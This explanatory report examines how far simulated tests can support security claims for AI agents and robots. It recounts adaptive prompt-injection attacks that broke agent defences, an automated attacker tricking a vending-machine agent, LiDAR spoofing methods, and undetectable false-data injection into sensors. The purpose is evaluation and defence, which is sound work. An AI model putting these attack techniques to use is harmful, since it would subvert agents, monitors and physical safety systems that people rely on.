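Testers have paired simulated trials of the robot arm with real ones, and the results agreed, so transfer from simulation to the real arm is rated Moderate for ordinary tasks. The paired trials did not include falsified camera images, so they are not evidence that simulated results would match real ones when the images are falsified.

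### A robot with a spoofed camera

A few invented grades illustrate how the rule applies to the warehouse robot. Suppose the team wants to claim that the robot will not hit a shelf or a person when someone shines light into its depth camera.

| Necessary evidence | What the team has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Attack injection | Shifted depth values, with no model of the light that causes them | Weak |
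| Sensing fidelity | A simulated camera that matches the real one in normal lighting only | Weak |
| Timing | Delays measured on the real controller, but not under full load | Moderate |
| Braking and contact | Stopping distances measured with one load | Moderate |
| Sim-to-real transfer | No comparison between a simulated attack and a real one | Absent |

This claim gets a grade of Absent under the rule. The simulator may also offer exact replays and complete records, which would each be graded Strong, but the lowest grade decides the result. The team can still claim that the software keeps its distance from simulated shelves when depth readings are off by up to two centimetres. The team can also say whether a new version of the software does better than the old one on the same runs.

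The team could improve the grade with fairly little work by repeating some of the attacks on the real robot, at low speed in an empty aisle. If that raised transfer to Moderate, the claim would rise to Weak. To raise the claim to Moderate, the team would have to use the real images to correct both the simulated camera and the model of the attack.

A million more simulated runs would leave the grade at Absent. Suppose the team has 1,000 runs without a collision, and 20% of real lamp attacks produce images that the simulator cannot generate. Even if the runs represent the other 80% perfectly, they show only that the collision rate in that group is below 0.3%. The rate in the remaining 20% could be as high as 100%. The team can therefore say only that the overall rate is below 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.24%. A million more runs without a collision would lower this limit to 20.0002%. In practice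 the team would not know the 20% figure, because it would need real attacks to estimate it.

More runs help when a claim is weak because the team ran too few, as with the rare crashes on the simulated car's winding track.

The team might instead add a safety monitor, a separate program that stops the robot when it gets too close to something. Singh and colleagues accept that a monitor can change what the team has to show. If the monitor can stop the robot whatever the learned software does, the safety claim may no longer depend on that software's perception. The team must then show that the monitor has reliable sensors, reacts in time and can stop the robot.

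A monitor does not protect the robot from a falsified image if both use the same camera. Suppose the monitor stops the robot within 50 centimetres of an obstacle, and a lamp makes a shelf 40 centimetres away appear to be 1.5 metres away. The monitor receives the false distance too and lets the robot drive on. It would still catch planning errors when the image is accurate. The lamp would not affect an ultrasonic sensor, which measures distance with sound, but the team would then need evidence about attacks on that sensor. The monitor can also stop the robot too late. At 1.5 metres per second, a 0.4-second delay in the stop signal lets the robot travel another 60 centimetres.

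### Objections to the rule

Singh and colleagues assigned the grades using their own judgement, and said in the first version that this was not an independent expert assessment. Their revision shows how much these judgements can vary. In the June 2026 version, the web-agent example was Weak on containment and Absent on real-account consequences. In November, it was Absent on containment and Weak on the transfer of consequences. The overall grade was Absent both times, but a developer deciding what to fix first would have received different advice.

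They reply that numerical scores would imply more precision than the evidence usually allows, and that their written criteria and cited sources let critics challenge any single grade. A test of agreement would be more convincing. Several engineers could grade the same sandbox separately and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system is deployed.

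The choice of necessary dimensions is also open to dispute. Adding a dimension can never raise the minimum grade, so someone could add a demanding dimension to get a claim rejected or drop one to get it approved. Singh and colleagues answer that the list should come from an analysis of hazards and threats, within the limits set by existing standards. For example, ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles and IEC 62443 for industrial control systems both require evidence about cyberattacks. Singh and colleagues add that nobody may remove a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient.

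The first version acknowledged that no such standard yet covers agents that use software tools. The verdict on those agents, the harshest of the four grades, therefore rests on the least settled list and is easier to contest. Even so, a claim about real accounts seems to need some evidence on containing harm to them.

The rule can also be too blunt to separate good work from bad. Singh and colleagues grade transfer as Weak for all nine families of simulators, digital twins and security testbeds in their survey, so a field claim that relies on a typical member of any family is Weak at best, however good the rest of the evidence. But they also say that a particular test campaign needs its own grades, so a team that measures transfer itself can earn a higher one.

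Taking the minimum rating also fails to account for how weaknesses combine. Suppose the robot passes a shelf with eight centimetres to spare. A depth error of five centimetres would be harmless on its own, and so would a late stop that carries the robot five centimetres too far, but together they would cause a collision. If sensing and timing are both rated Moderate, the rule still gives an overall rating of Moderate.

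Caban instead multiplies the validities of an evaluation's three stages, which are writing the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. In his model, the product V₁ × V₂ × V₃ is the upper limit on the validity of the whole evaluation. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains, whereas taking the minimum would give 70%. The difference grows with the number of weak stages. Five stages at 70% each would leave at most about 17% under multiplication, but still 70% under the minimum.

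Multiplication requires numbers, and Caban could not quantify the judging stage for any of the five widely used benchmark configurations to which he applied the model. It also assumes that the losses are independent, and he presents the formula as a heuristic rather than a theorem. Singh and colleagues keep the minimum but say that the written argument for the claim must include any interactions between dimensions. They add that Strong grades on every dimension would not prove that the evidence is sufficient.

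This also limits what a company can learn from a grade when deciding whether to deploy. The first version of the paper called the rule a conservative lower bound. The November version withdraws that claim, and according to it the rule gives neither a probability of safety nor a lower bound on reliability. A robot with a Weak grade may be safe, and one with a Moderate grade may have a fatal flaw. The company can use the grade only to judge how strong a conclusion the evidence supports and which evidence to improve first.

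### Verification, validation and NASA's standard

Engineers who simulate physical systems have long separated verification from validation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. A simulated camera that adds exactly two centimetres to every distance, as its specification requires, passes verification. It still fails validation for this purpose if a lamp can blank out half of a real camera's image and the model omits that effect. The critic agents that check Mirror Dimension's generated sites are doing verification.

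NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation of the *Columbia* space shuttle accident. The standard's guidance lists eleven factors, such as the source of the data, validation and uncertainty, with example grades from 0 to 4. Applied to the spoofed camera, the validation grades would work roughly as follows:

- Grade 1 requires a sound description of how light affects the camera.
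- Grade 2 requires a match with measurements from a similar camera.
- Grade 3 requires a match with the robot's own camera in a representative setting, such as a laboratory aisle.
- Grade 4 requires a match in the working warehouse, across the full range of conditions in which the robot operates.

NASA advises against combining the factor grades because it considers the factors largely independent. The weakest-link rule goes against this advice, although Singh and colleagues also keep the separate grades and use the lowest grade only to limit what readers may conclude.

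The two approaches are closer than they appear. In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, a proposal written while NASA was drafting its first standard, Blattnig, Green and colleagues opposed taking an average or a minimum when combining results from many different models in one decision. But when they chose categories for grading a single model, they included only those with possible "show-stopping" flaws, which high scores elsewhere could not offset. The weakest-link rule rests on the same reasoning, but Blattnig and colleagues left the decision-maker to apply it, writing that "a scale cannot replace good judgment."

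Such a scale was hard to agree on. Five of NASA's ten centres objected to adopting the proposed standard in 2008, according to NASA slides (2010). A newer NASA handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the current standard to AI models.

None of the standards that Singh and colleagues compared has a dedicated format for recording paired trials in simulation and reality. NASA's validation grades also don't account for attackers. Even the highest grade covers only the system's intended operating range, and an attacker with a bright enough lamp can push the camera outside it.

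## The case that no simulated test can establish security against an adaptive attacker

Even a simulated camera that matched the real one perfectly would leave open which light an attacker will shine into it. Some security researchers conclude that testing alone cannot show that an agent is secure against an adaptive attacker, one who studies the agent and its defences and changes the attack accordingly. Their argument runs as follows:

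1. A test tries a finite number of attacks, which the testers take from some source, such as a list of old attacks or a program that writes new ones.
2. A real attacker searches for one attack that works and learns from each failure.
3. The best attack may be one that the testers' source would almost never produce, or could not produce at all.
4. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about how the agent will fare against the best attack.

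The argument also applies to live tests, but it matters most for simulation because testers can run so many attacks there that finding no successful ones looks convincing.

### Sampling and searching

Let f(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds. If testers draw attacks at random from a source D, their results estimate the average of f(a) over D. The attacker needs only the attack with the largest f(a) among those within reach, which in the state-adversarial model are those B(s) permits. The average can be close to 0 even when the largest value is 1.

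Suppose a browser agent ignores the injected instruction in all of 3,000 independent trials. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test attacks. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, and the testers would need roughly 300,000 trials without a failure to show that rate with the same confidence.

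An average of 0.1% can also describe very different situations. Every injected review might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of working each time an agent reads it. Or one review in 1,000 might work every time, in which case an attacker who finds it can post it in many shops and steer every agent that reads it.

An attacker who learns from failures needs far fewer tries than one who doesn't. Suppose an injection works only if its wording, format and position on the page are all right, and each guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. An attacker who guesses all three again on every try needs 1,000 tries on average. If the agent's responses show which features are right, the attacker can find them one at a time, in about 30 tries.

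### Defences that passed fixed tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much adaptation helps attackers. It tested 12 recent defences, ten against injected instructions and two against users seeking harmful answers. Most of the original evaluations had used known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets, and had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

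In their main automated attack on agents, a language model proposes an injection, receives the agent's response and a second model's score, and writes improved versions. The attack had up to 800 tries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table compares it with a single fixed attack included in AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. PIGuard screens incoming text for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and treats any tool call that recurs as a sign of injection. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injections.

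| Model and defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| MetaSecAlign with PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 |

Nasr and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model and defence, including models with no defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against 12 of them, but the adaptive attack succeeded between 47% and 89% of the time against the same 12. No successes in 80 scenarios would normally imply a failure rate below about 4%. That bound would be correct for the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack's success rate was more than ten times as high as the bound.

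Part of the increase comes from having more tries, because the adaptive attack counts as successful if any of its 800 attempts works. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of adapting in *GPT-Red*, a paper on the attacking model that OpenAI uses to test its agents. Given the same number of tries, the same language model did better when it could refine its attack after each response than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

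Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison with the automated search, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants because many people attacked each scenario, while the search made a single run. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

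The search broke MELON, which its developers had presented as a mathematically provable defence. On Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, and in 95% once the attacking model had a description of it. The design relied on the attacker not knowing what the second run would ask for. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation cannot prove a defence robust, and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

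### Results from 2026

Newer models resist injections much better, but the results still depend heavily on who attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Every model failed at least once, and 8,648 attempts succeeded in total.

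Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attacks on the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, or 35%. The second figure is closer to the real risk from an attacker with a particular goal and plenty of time. For every model, successes also kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that the contest's participants were running out of attacks.

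The same contest showed that testing with a list of old attacks can mislead. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks against every model. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A tester who used only the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL would therefore have found no weakness in Opus, even though other attacks had beaten it.

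These models are now out of date, and the organisers have repeated the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds by August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the autumn, attacks from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

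Kurakin and colleagues then tested whether that meant the problem was solved. They built 100 simulated scenarios in which the attacker tried to make the agent call a particular tool unrelated to the user's task. Sixteen attacking agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Each attacking agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of 320.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in all 100 scenarios when the attacker was any of three weaker Gemini models, with 150 tries per scenario. That result would ordinarily put its failure rate below about 3%. But when Argon itself attacked the same defender in the same scenarios, it broke 13 of them with 150 tries and 34 with the full 320.

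Memory also made the attackers stronger. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35% of scenarios when the attackers started each one without stored strategies, but in only 5% when they could keep a record of what had worked in earlier scenarios. *SIR* (2026) also found that an attacker that learned from its failures outperformed hand-written injections against agents that operate a computer through its screen, on all three models tested.

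Kurakin and colleagues' results probably overstate the danger to a deployed product. They switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and an agent may make a harmless tool call more readily than it would send out a password. In a smaller experiment with those defences on, a weaker attacker limited to 25 tries broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

### Limiting what untrusted content can influence

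*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives a reason to expect such results to continue. It argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next.

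This does not set a minimum failure rate, and training has clearly reduced the rate. But it explains why nobody can list all the dangerous inputs, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use ordinary, deterministic software to limit what the system can then do. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

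An early design of this kind is CaMeL (2025), by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, including AgentDojo's first author, Debenedetti. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how CaMeL divides the work. A planning model writes a program after reading only the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second language model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

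Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. The planning model writes a program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The instruction can still change the extracted account number, so the developer needs a policy that blocks payments to an account number found only in an email.

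*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their experiments because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They also point out that such designs suit a limited set of tasks. An agent that must read a document to find out what to do next cannot plan every step in advance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that CaMeL relies on correctly written policies, and that several steps may together cause harm even if each is permitted.

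### What Secure-CUA proves

Browser agents are harder to protect this way. A program that calls a bank's payment tool by name gets that tool, but one that tells a browser agent to click a button relies on a model to find the button on a screen that may contain the attacker's text. Choudhary and colleagues attacked this step in CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for graphical interfaces. The user had asked the agent to upvote a forum post. In four of five runs, misleading text on the page made the agent downvote a different post, even though its program had not changed.

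The Secure-CUA design starts from a model of what the attacker can change. It divides each observation into a trusted part, oᵀ, and an untrusted part, oᵁ. An admissible corruption of the true state s leaves the trusted part unchanged and may put anything in the untrusted part. The set of admissible corruptions, B(s), restricts where a change can occur, but not its size. The attacker may also choose each corruption after seeing how the agent behaved earlier.

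Choudhary and colleagues then require two properties at every step. Generation integrity means that untrusted content affects the agent's choice of action only in ways fixed beforehand:

a = f(oᵀ, e(oᵁ)) for every admissible oᵁ

Here, a is the action, e specifies what to extract from the untrusted part, and f specifies how to use it. Both e and f depend only on trusted information. When Bob asks the agent to copy a review into the Description field, e returns the review's text and f allows it only as the text to type, so the review cannot change the destination to the Title field.

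Grounding integrity means that the resulting clicks and keystrokes reach the intended object d, whatever the untrusted part contains:

Target[Ground(a, (oᵀ, oᵁ))] = d for every admissible oᵁ

Ground turns the action into clicks and keystrokes, and Target is the object they act on. The attack on CaMeL-CUA broke this second requirement.

Secure-CUA handles Bob's request in five steps:

1. The runtime, a trusted program that controls the browser, covers the untrusted parts of the page with numbered placeholders.
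2. A language model sees the covered page and writes a short program for the next action: read the review's region and type the result into Description.
3. An isolated model reads that region and returns the text. The first model never sees it.
4. Another model finds the Description field on the covered page.
5. The runtime clicks the field and inserts the text.

The agent writes a new program for each action, so it can adapt as pages change. CaMeL-CUA, which writes one program for the whole task, completed 13.2% of the test tasks, far below the rates for Secure-CUA and the unprotected agent.

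The theorem is that no admissible attacker can make any finite run violate either property if both properties hold at every reachable step and the runtime controls every interaction with the browser. The proof is by induction. A run with no steps violates neither property. If the first t steps are sound, the next begins in a reachable state, where generation integrity constrains the action and grounding integrity constrains its target, so the first t + 1 steps are sound too. Adaptation doesn't help the attacker because both properties cover every admissible corruption. The proof doesn't rely on a sample of attacks, so the gap between sampling and searching doesn't affect it.

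Most of the difficulty in the induction lies in its assumptions. Secure-CUA meets the two requirements only if the runtime and interpreter work correctly, the model in step 4 finds the right field on the covered page, and the labels mark everything an attacker can write as untrusted. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labelling rules by hand, with 231 entries for four websites, and one missing entry could expose the planning model to an attacker's text. Tasks also take about three times as long with the protection.

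The theorem doesn't guarantee that the permitted information is true, either. If Bob asks for the kettle with the best reviews, fake reviews can still decide which one the agent buys. The water-plant controller shows this limit more clearly. It already runs a fixed program that starts the pump when the level reading is low, and the reading can only supply a number. A falsified reading still makes it overfill the tank. Designs like Secure-CUA can stop untrusted content from acting as instructions, but they need other evidence, such as a second sensor, to detect false information.

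### Adaptive attackers inside the sandbox

Supporters of simulation can accept much of this argument and reply that testers can run adaptive attackers too. OpenAI trained GPT-Red for this purpose in simulated environments, rewarding it for each valid attack that succeeded and rewarding the defending models for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues also gave GPT-Red a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red developed an attack in the simulation that worked on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

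OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate on the contest scenarios fell below 4%. This is much better evidence of security than withstanding a fixed list of attacks. But GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing, so another attacker might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. Argon's perfect record against weaker attackers shows the risk of treating today's strongest attacker as the strongest possible one.

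A failure in the sandbox is more informative than a pass. One successful injection proves that a weakness exists, at least in the simulated system, and developers can work on it without knowing how many others remain. Testers can also use a strong attacker to compare agents. When Argon attacked with its full budget, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1% of scenarios and Argon itself in 66%, which is progress even though neither is secure. A weak attacker can hide such differences, as AgentDojo's fixed attack did when it scored 0% against 12 combinations of very different strength.

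Real attackers may also have fewer advantages than the ones in these studies. In the public contest, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. If a provider blocks an attacker after ten tries, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at all. David C recommends monitoring for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks. Blocking and monitoring are less effective if the attacker can practise elsewhere, as GPT-Red did before it approached the real vending machine agent.

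A proof's assumptions still have to be tested, but testing them can be easier than searching for the best injection. To check Secure-CUA's labels, a tester could put a harmless marker in every field that an outsider can edit and see whether any marker shows on the covered page. The marker needn't be persuasive, since any outside text that gets through is a fault. The tester could also measure how often the model in step 4 picks the wrong field. Random trials are better suited to this than to testing resistance to injections, because the attacker's words never reach the model. The attacker can still affect the size and position of the covered areas, so the trials would have to vary those too.

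## How physical limits constrain attackers, and what changes for software agents

Secure-CUA's guarantee depends on labels that its developers wrote by hand. Robots and water plants are subject to physical limits that nobody had to write, such as the speed of light and the conservation of mass, and neither an attacker nor an agent can break them. These limits help testers by restricting what an attacker can inject into a sensor, letting engineers check readings against each other, and giving simulators equations that engineers can compare with measurements. Testers of browser agents don't have this help unless people build a substitute.

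### What an attacker can inject into a laser range sensor

A LiDAR measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. If a reflection arrives after time t, the object is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. The sensor repeats this in many directions and outputs a point cloud, the set of positions it measured. An attacker can add false points by firing another laser into the sensor.

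The speed of light limits where an attacker can make false points appear to a LiDAR sensor. Suppose the attacker stands 30 metres away and fires a pulse back as soon as each LiDAR pulse arrives. The attacker's pulse cannot reach the sensor sooner than a reflection from 30 metres would, so every false point appears at least 30 metres away. To make a fake car appear 10 metres away, the attacker has to fire before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, which means predicting when the LiDAR will send it.

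Older LiDARs fire in a fixed pattern, so an attacker can predict when they will fire. Many newer ones vary the timing at random to avoid interference from other LiDARs. If the attacker's prediction is wrong by Δt, the false point is off by cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light, so a 10-nanosecond error shifts the point by 1.5 metres. Some models also fingerprint their pulses to try to accept only reflections of their own light.

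Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine LiDARs and measured how many false points they could inject into seven of them.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points | Can the attacker choose the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Fixed timing, one pulse at a time | 6,523 | Yes |
| VLP-32c | Fixed timing, two pulses at a time | 9,711 | No |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
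| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
| XT32 | Fingerprinted pulses | 113 | No |

The attacker could draw a chosen shape, such as a car or a person, only on the VLP-16 lidar. The VLP-32c fires two pulses at once and the attacker's wide beam affects both, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. The Horizon's random timing stopped the attacker from choosing a pattern, but the attacker could still scatter thousands of false points across the scene.

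A tester can use such measurements to define B(s), the set of observations that the attacker can produce. For a robot with a VLP-16, the set should include a fake pallet in the middle of an aisle. Its points should be slightly out of place, because Sato and colleagues measured errors of about 10 centimetres within one scan and 35 centimetres between scans. A simulator that draws a perfect, steady pallet would overstate the attack. For a robot with a Horizon, the tester could leave out the pallet but would have to include a scene full of noise, in which the real shelves may disappear.

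### Limits that have moved

The speed of light is fixed, but most of the figures in the table depend on the attacker's equipment. An attack in 2017 produced about 10 false points, and attacks in 2020 and 2022 produced about 200. Sato and colleagues produced more than 6,000 on the same model of LiDAR by improving the lens and the electronics.

This increase undermined the common assumption that attackers cannot inject a realistic car. A realistic car directly ahead takes about 2,000 points spread over 15 degrees. Earlier attackers could inject fewer than 200 points over less than 8 degrees, so they had to find a small pattern that the object-detection software would mistake for a car. Sato and colleagues warn that defences relying on this assumption may no longer work. A tester who had set B(s) at 200 points in 2020 would have approved robots that were vulnerable three years later.

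Researchers have also extended the range of LiDAR spoofing and the vehicle speeds at which it works. Earlier demonstrations worked from at most 15 metres away and on vehicles moving at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that found the LiDAR with an infrared camera, kept the laser pointed at it with a motor, and worked from 110 metres away against a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour.

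Heat also limits attackers. An attacker can defeat a fingerprint by firing so often that some pulses match it by chance, but rapid firing overheats the laser and weakens its pulses. The 2025 study used partial knowledge of the LiDAR's scan to choose when to let the laser cool, so the same laser could fire more than 25 times as often as in the group's earlier attack. The new attack removed over 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on each of three commercial LiDARs. In a full test, a car running the Autoware driving software failed to detect a mock car ahead and crashed into it.

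Heat still limits the attacker, but less than it seemed to. A more complex fingerprint also requires more laser light, which could harm people's eyes. Manufacturers have to respect that limit, but attackers can ignore it. A tester who sets B(s) from published measurements should therefore record the measurements' date and also try attacks somewhat stronger than any researchers have demonstrated.

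### Checking one sensor against another

Physical law also connects readings to each other. Suppose three sensors measure the level in a tank, and the true level is 5 metres. An engineer estimates the level by averaging the readings, then subtracts this estimate from each reading to get the residuals. If the sensors agree, the residuals are zero.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
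| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 | No alarm, correct estimate |
| 8, 5, 5 | 6 | 2, −1, −1 | Alarm, and the false sensor has the largest residual |
| 8, 8, 5 | 7 | 1, 1, −2 | Alarm, but the honest sensor has the largest residual |
| 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 | No alarm, and the estimate is 3 metres too high |

A common remedy is to discard the reading with the largest residual and recalculate. This works when one reading is false, but when two are false it discards the only true one, and the remaining sensors both read 8. The sum of the squared residuals doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is 6 in both.

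The undetectable attack in the last row has a general form, which Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) describe in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Grid operators estimate quantities such as the voltage angle at each junction from a large number of meters. In a common simplified model, the readings are

z = Hx + e

where x holds the n unknown state variables, z holds the m readings, e holds the ordinary measurement errors, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ.

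Suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any set of errors that the attacker wants in the estimate. The best fit then moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual does not change, because the false readings are what the meters would show if the state had changed by c. For the tank, H is a column of three ones and c is 3, so the attacker adds 3 to every reading.

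The attacker has to control every meter at which Hc is not zero. Even in a large grid, this can be a small number of meters, because most readings depend only on nearby parts of the network. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on a standard simulated grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker needed only 10 meters to shift one chosen variable by a chosen amount.

In a longer version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable falsification, no matter which meters those are. They also extend the attack to exploit the alarm threshold, which operators cannot set to zero because even meters that nobody has tampered with are never exact. If the threshold for the tank is 0.5, an attacker with one sensor can raise its reading by about 0.6 metres without setting off the alarm. That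 moves the estimate by only 0.2 metres, so the check still greatly limits the damage.

This attack would be harder in practice than in theory. Attackers would need to know H, which changes whenever the operator takes equipment out of service, and the linear approximation that Liu and colleagues used becomes less accurate for large grids. Many of the meters are also inside protected substations, so the sensor check depends partly on security. Physics determines how many meters an attacker must falsify, but fences, locks and network security limit which ones the attacker can reach.

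### When the true state is beyond recovery

An operator who detects a fault may still be unable to work out the true state. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) calculates how many sensors can be false before the operator can no longer recover the state. In its basic model, the state x(t) changes according to x(t+1) = Ax(t), and p sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where e(t) is the error the attacker adds. The attacker controls a fixed set of up to q sensors and can add any number to their readings. The operator knows A and C but not which sensors are false.

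After T steps, the operator can recover the initial state if and only if

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two possible initial states, and supp gives the set of sensors whose readings that difference would change. Any two different initial states must therefore produce different readings at more than 2q sensors over the T steps.

The factor of two arises because an attacker can make two different true states produce the same readings. Suppose four tank sensors read 8, 8, 5 and 5, and the attacker controls two of them. The true level might be 5, with two readings raised, or 8, with two readings lowered. Both cases give the same readings, so no algorithm can always identify the true level.

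The operator can recover the system's true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that in almost all systems the operator can tolerate any number of false sensors below half, such as one out of three or four, or two out of five. Readings from more time steps can help, but only until the number of steps equals the number of state variables.

A real grid can be an exception to "almost all," which is meant in its technical sense, because most of the entries in H are zero. On the 300-junction grid, a quick search by Liu and colleagues found an undetectable falsification that needed at most four meters. The 2q condition therefore fails at q = 2 for an operator with a single set of readings. An attacker who falsifies the right two of the 1,122 meters can leave that operator unable to decide between two states.

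Other physical facts can resolve some of these ambiguities. If the tank is only 6 metres tall, a level of 8 is impossible, so the operator can recover the true level from the readings 8, 8 and 5. Fawzi and colleagues mention that engineers could restrict the possible states in this way, but their results allow any state and any size of attack.

The main benefit for a tester is a manageable list of cases. There are only seven combinations of three sensors that an attacker might control, and the tester can work out the consequences of each with the algebra. The tester can then use the sandbox to check what the controller does after an alarm, such as whether it stops the pump or continues with the majority reading.

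### Using different kinds of sensor

If one attack can affect all three level sensors, adding a fourth of the same type may not help. Engineers can instead use the conservation of mass to compare the level with the flow. For a tank with cross-section S, level h, inflow Qᵢₙ and outflow Qₒᵤₜ,

S × dh/dt = Qᵢₙ − Qₒᵤₜ

Suppose a water tank has a cross-sectional area of 10 square metres, a pump adds 20 litres per second and customers use 10. The water level then rises 6 centimetres a minute. If an attacker falsifies the level reading to show the tank emptying, the reading will contradict the flow meters, and the attacker will have to falsify those too.

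The attacker could instead introduce the error slowly. If the engineer allows a mismatch of 1 litre per second for ordinary meter error, the attacker can let the reported level drift from the true one by 6 millimetres a minute. At that rate, a 3-metre error would take more than eight hours to build up. That might give an operator time to check the tank, but a ten-minute test would miss the attack.

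LiDARs need a similar outside check. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that a defender who has only the point cloud cannot statistically distinguish a jamming attack's false points from real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check by comparing LiDAR readings with those of inertial sensors, which measure a vehicle's own motion and do not respond to a laser.

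The attack in their study targets vehicles that work out their position by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones. It injects a false wall that repeatedly moves towards or away from the vehicle. The matching software ignores points that are too far from any point in the earlier scan, so the wall must not move too fast. When the distance limit was 1 metre, the attack worked best with the wall moving at 9.8 metres per second, or just under 1 metre per scan at ten scans a second. In simulation, the moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall.

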